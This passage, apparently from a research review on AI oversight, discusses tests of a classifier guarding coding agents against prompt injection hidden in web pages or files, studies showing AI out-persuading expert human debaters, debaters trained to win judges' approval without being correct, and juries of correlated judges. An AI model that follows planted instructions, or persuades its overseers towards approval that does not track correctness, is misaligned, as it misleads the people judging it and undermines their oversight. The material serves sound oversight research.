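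A second outside company, Trajectory Labs, tested attacks in which instructions hidden in a web page or file try to take over the agent. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But on average only 0.09% succeeded against these models without the classifier, so the test gives little evidence of how much the classifier adds. The company had also developed the attacks against an older model. And even if all 72 scenarios fail, the usual statistical limit means that up to 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

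Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about the security of coding agents, accepts that the classifier is better than constantly asking people to approve commands. He wants more independent confirmation of the claims about hidden instructions, and he describes an attack through third-party software that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. Because these tests used an automatic reviewer, they can't show whether a person with the same helper would be harder to mislead.

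### AI that persuades better than experts

An overseer who questions an AI or reads a debate also has to listen to the system they are judging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) measured how persuasive such systems are in four experiments with 6,923 listeners and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or to one of several leading AI models. A control group chatted with an AI about something non-political.

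The human persuaders had good reasons to try hard. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics, did paid research and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how many points each group moved opinion relative to the control group.

| Human persuaders | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
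| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's. In the fourth experiment, listeners could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised donations by 21.3 pence compared with the control group, and canvassers from a fundraising firm raised them by 6.6 pence.

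The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited its messages to about the length and speed of the debaters', it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. Listeners were also largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that persuader's claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

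By September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This fading does little to protect oversight, because a judge usually gives a verdict straight after hearing the arguments, when the effect is largest. Delaying the verdict might help, but opinions weren't measured in between, so we don't know how long the delay would have to be.

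These experiments did not measure whether people judged worse. Most policy questions have no agreed correct answer, and a listener who moves towards a well-supported position may be judging better. The listeners also did not have to check anything, and they had no helper and no opposing speaker. They were closer to judges in a consultancy than in a debate, where an equally skilled opponent can answer. In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, greater persuasiveness made model judges more accurate when two debaters argued and less accurate when one consultant did.

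The results show that an overseer shouldn't rely on a feeling that the AI is honest. They also support limiting how much an AI may write, as Kenton and colleagues did with their 150-word limit for critics. But such a limit still leaves the AI as persuasive as a very good human debater.

### Training against the judge

The AI models in those conversations had been told to persuade, but had not been trained on these particular listeners. Training a model on human verdicts rewards it for winning approval, and Wen and colleagues found that this can raise approval without raising correctness. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem as a fundamental tension in debate, which gives models an incentive to persuade the judge.

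Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, argues that a judge's systematic errors can let a dishonest debater win, and proposes juries of people as a partial remedy. Juries help if the jurors' errors are fairly independent, but if the jurors share a bias, combining their verdicts can make the error worse.

A standard formula shows how much independence matters. Suppose each of three jurors is right 80% of the time. If p is that probability and ρ is the correlation between their errors, one simple model gives

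majority accuracy = p + p(1 − p)(2p − 1) × (1 − ρ)² / (1 + ρ)

The majority is right 89.6% of the time if the jurors' errors are independent (ρ = 0), but about 80.5% of the time if the errors have a correlation of 0.7. At that correlation, the two additional jurors improve on a single juror's accuracy by only half a percentage point.

Correlations that high occur among AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 in juries from one family of models and 0.94 to 0.97 in juries from another. Juries that mixed families also did worse than they would have with independent errors. People may differ from one another more than these models do, but the correlation between human jurors' errors would have to be measured for each kind of question.

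Voting improved people's accuracy after debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues. However, the debaters did not learn from the verdicts or know the judges' prior beliefs, so the experiment can't show how well a jury would resist a debater trained against it.

### Situations new to everyone

A situation can be unfamiliar to the judge but not to the helper. Most people know little about the topics that Carro and colleagues chose, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but the debating model could draw on what others had written about them. The results show that a debate can pass on existing knowledge, but an overseer needs more than that when no one has the knowledge yet.

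The other experiments did not test new situations either. Radiologists know what tumours look like, programmers know which commands destroy data, and the British policy questions were ordinary political ones. In the policy conversations, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among listeners who knew less about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. If this pattern extends to new situations, which the experiment did not test, an overseer would be most vulnerable to a persuasive AI where nobody knows much.

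Wholly new situations are hard to study because an experimenter must know the right answer to score a verdict. One substitute is to withhold a category of danger from both the person and the helper. For example, developers could train a classifier without any examples of commands that leak data, then test whether people who use it notice such a command.

Apollo's second round of tests was a limited version of this, covering only the classifier. Apollo kept one set of attacks secret while Anthropic improved the classifier. The improved classifier caught about half of the secret attacks it had previously missed, and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. The improvements therefore carried over to attacks Anthropic had not seen, but these were of the same broad types as the attacks it had seen.
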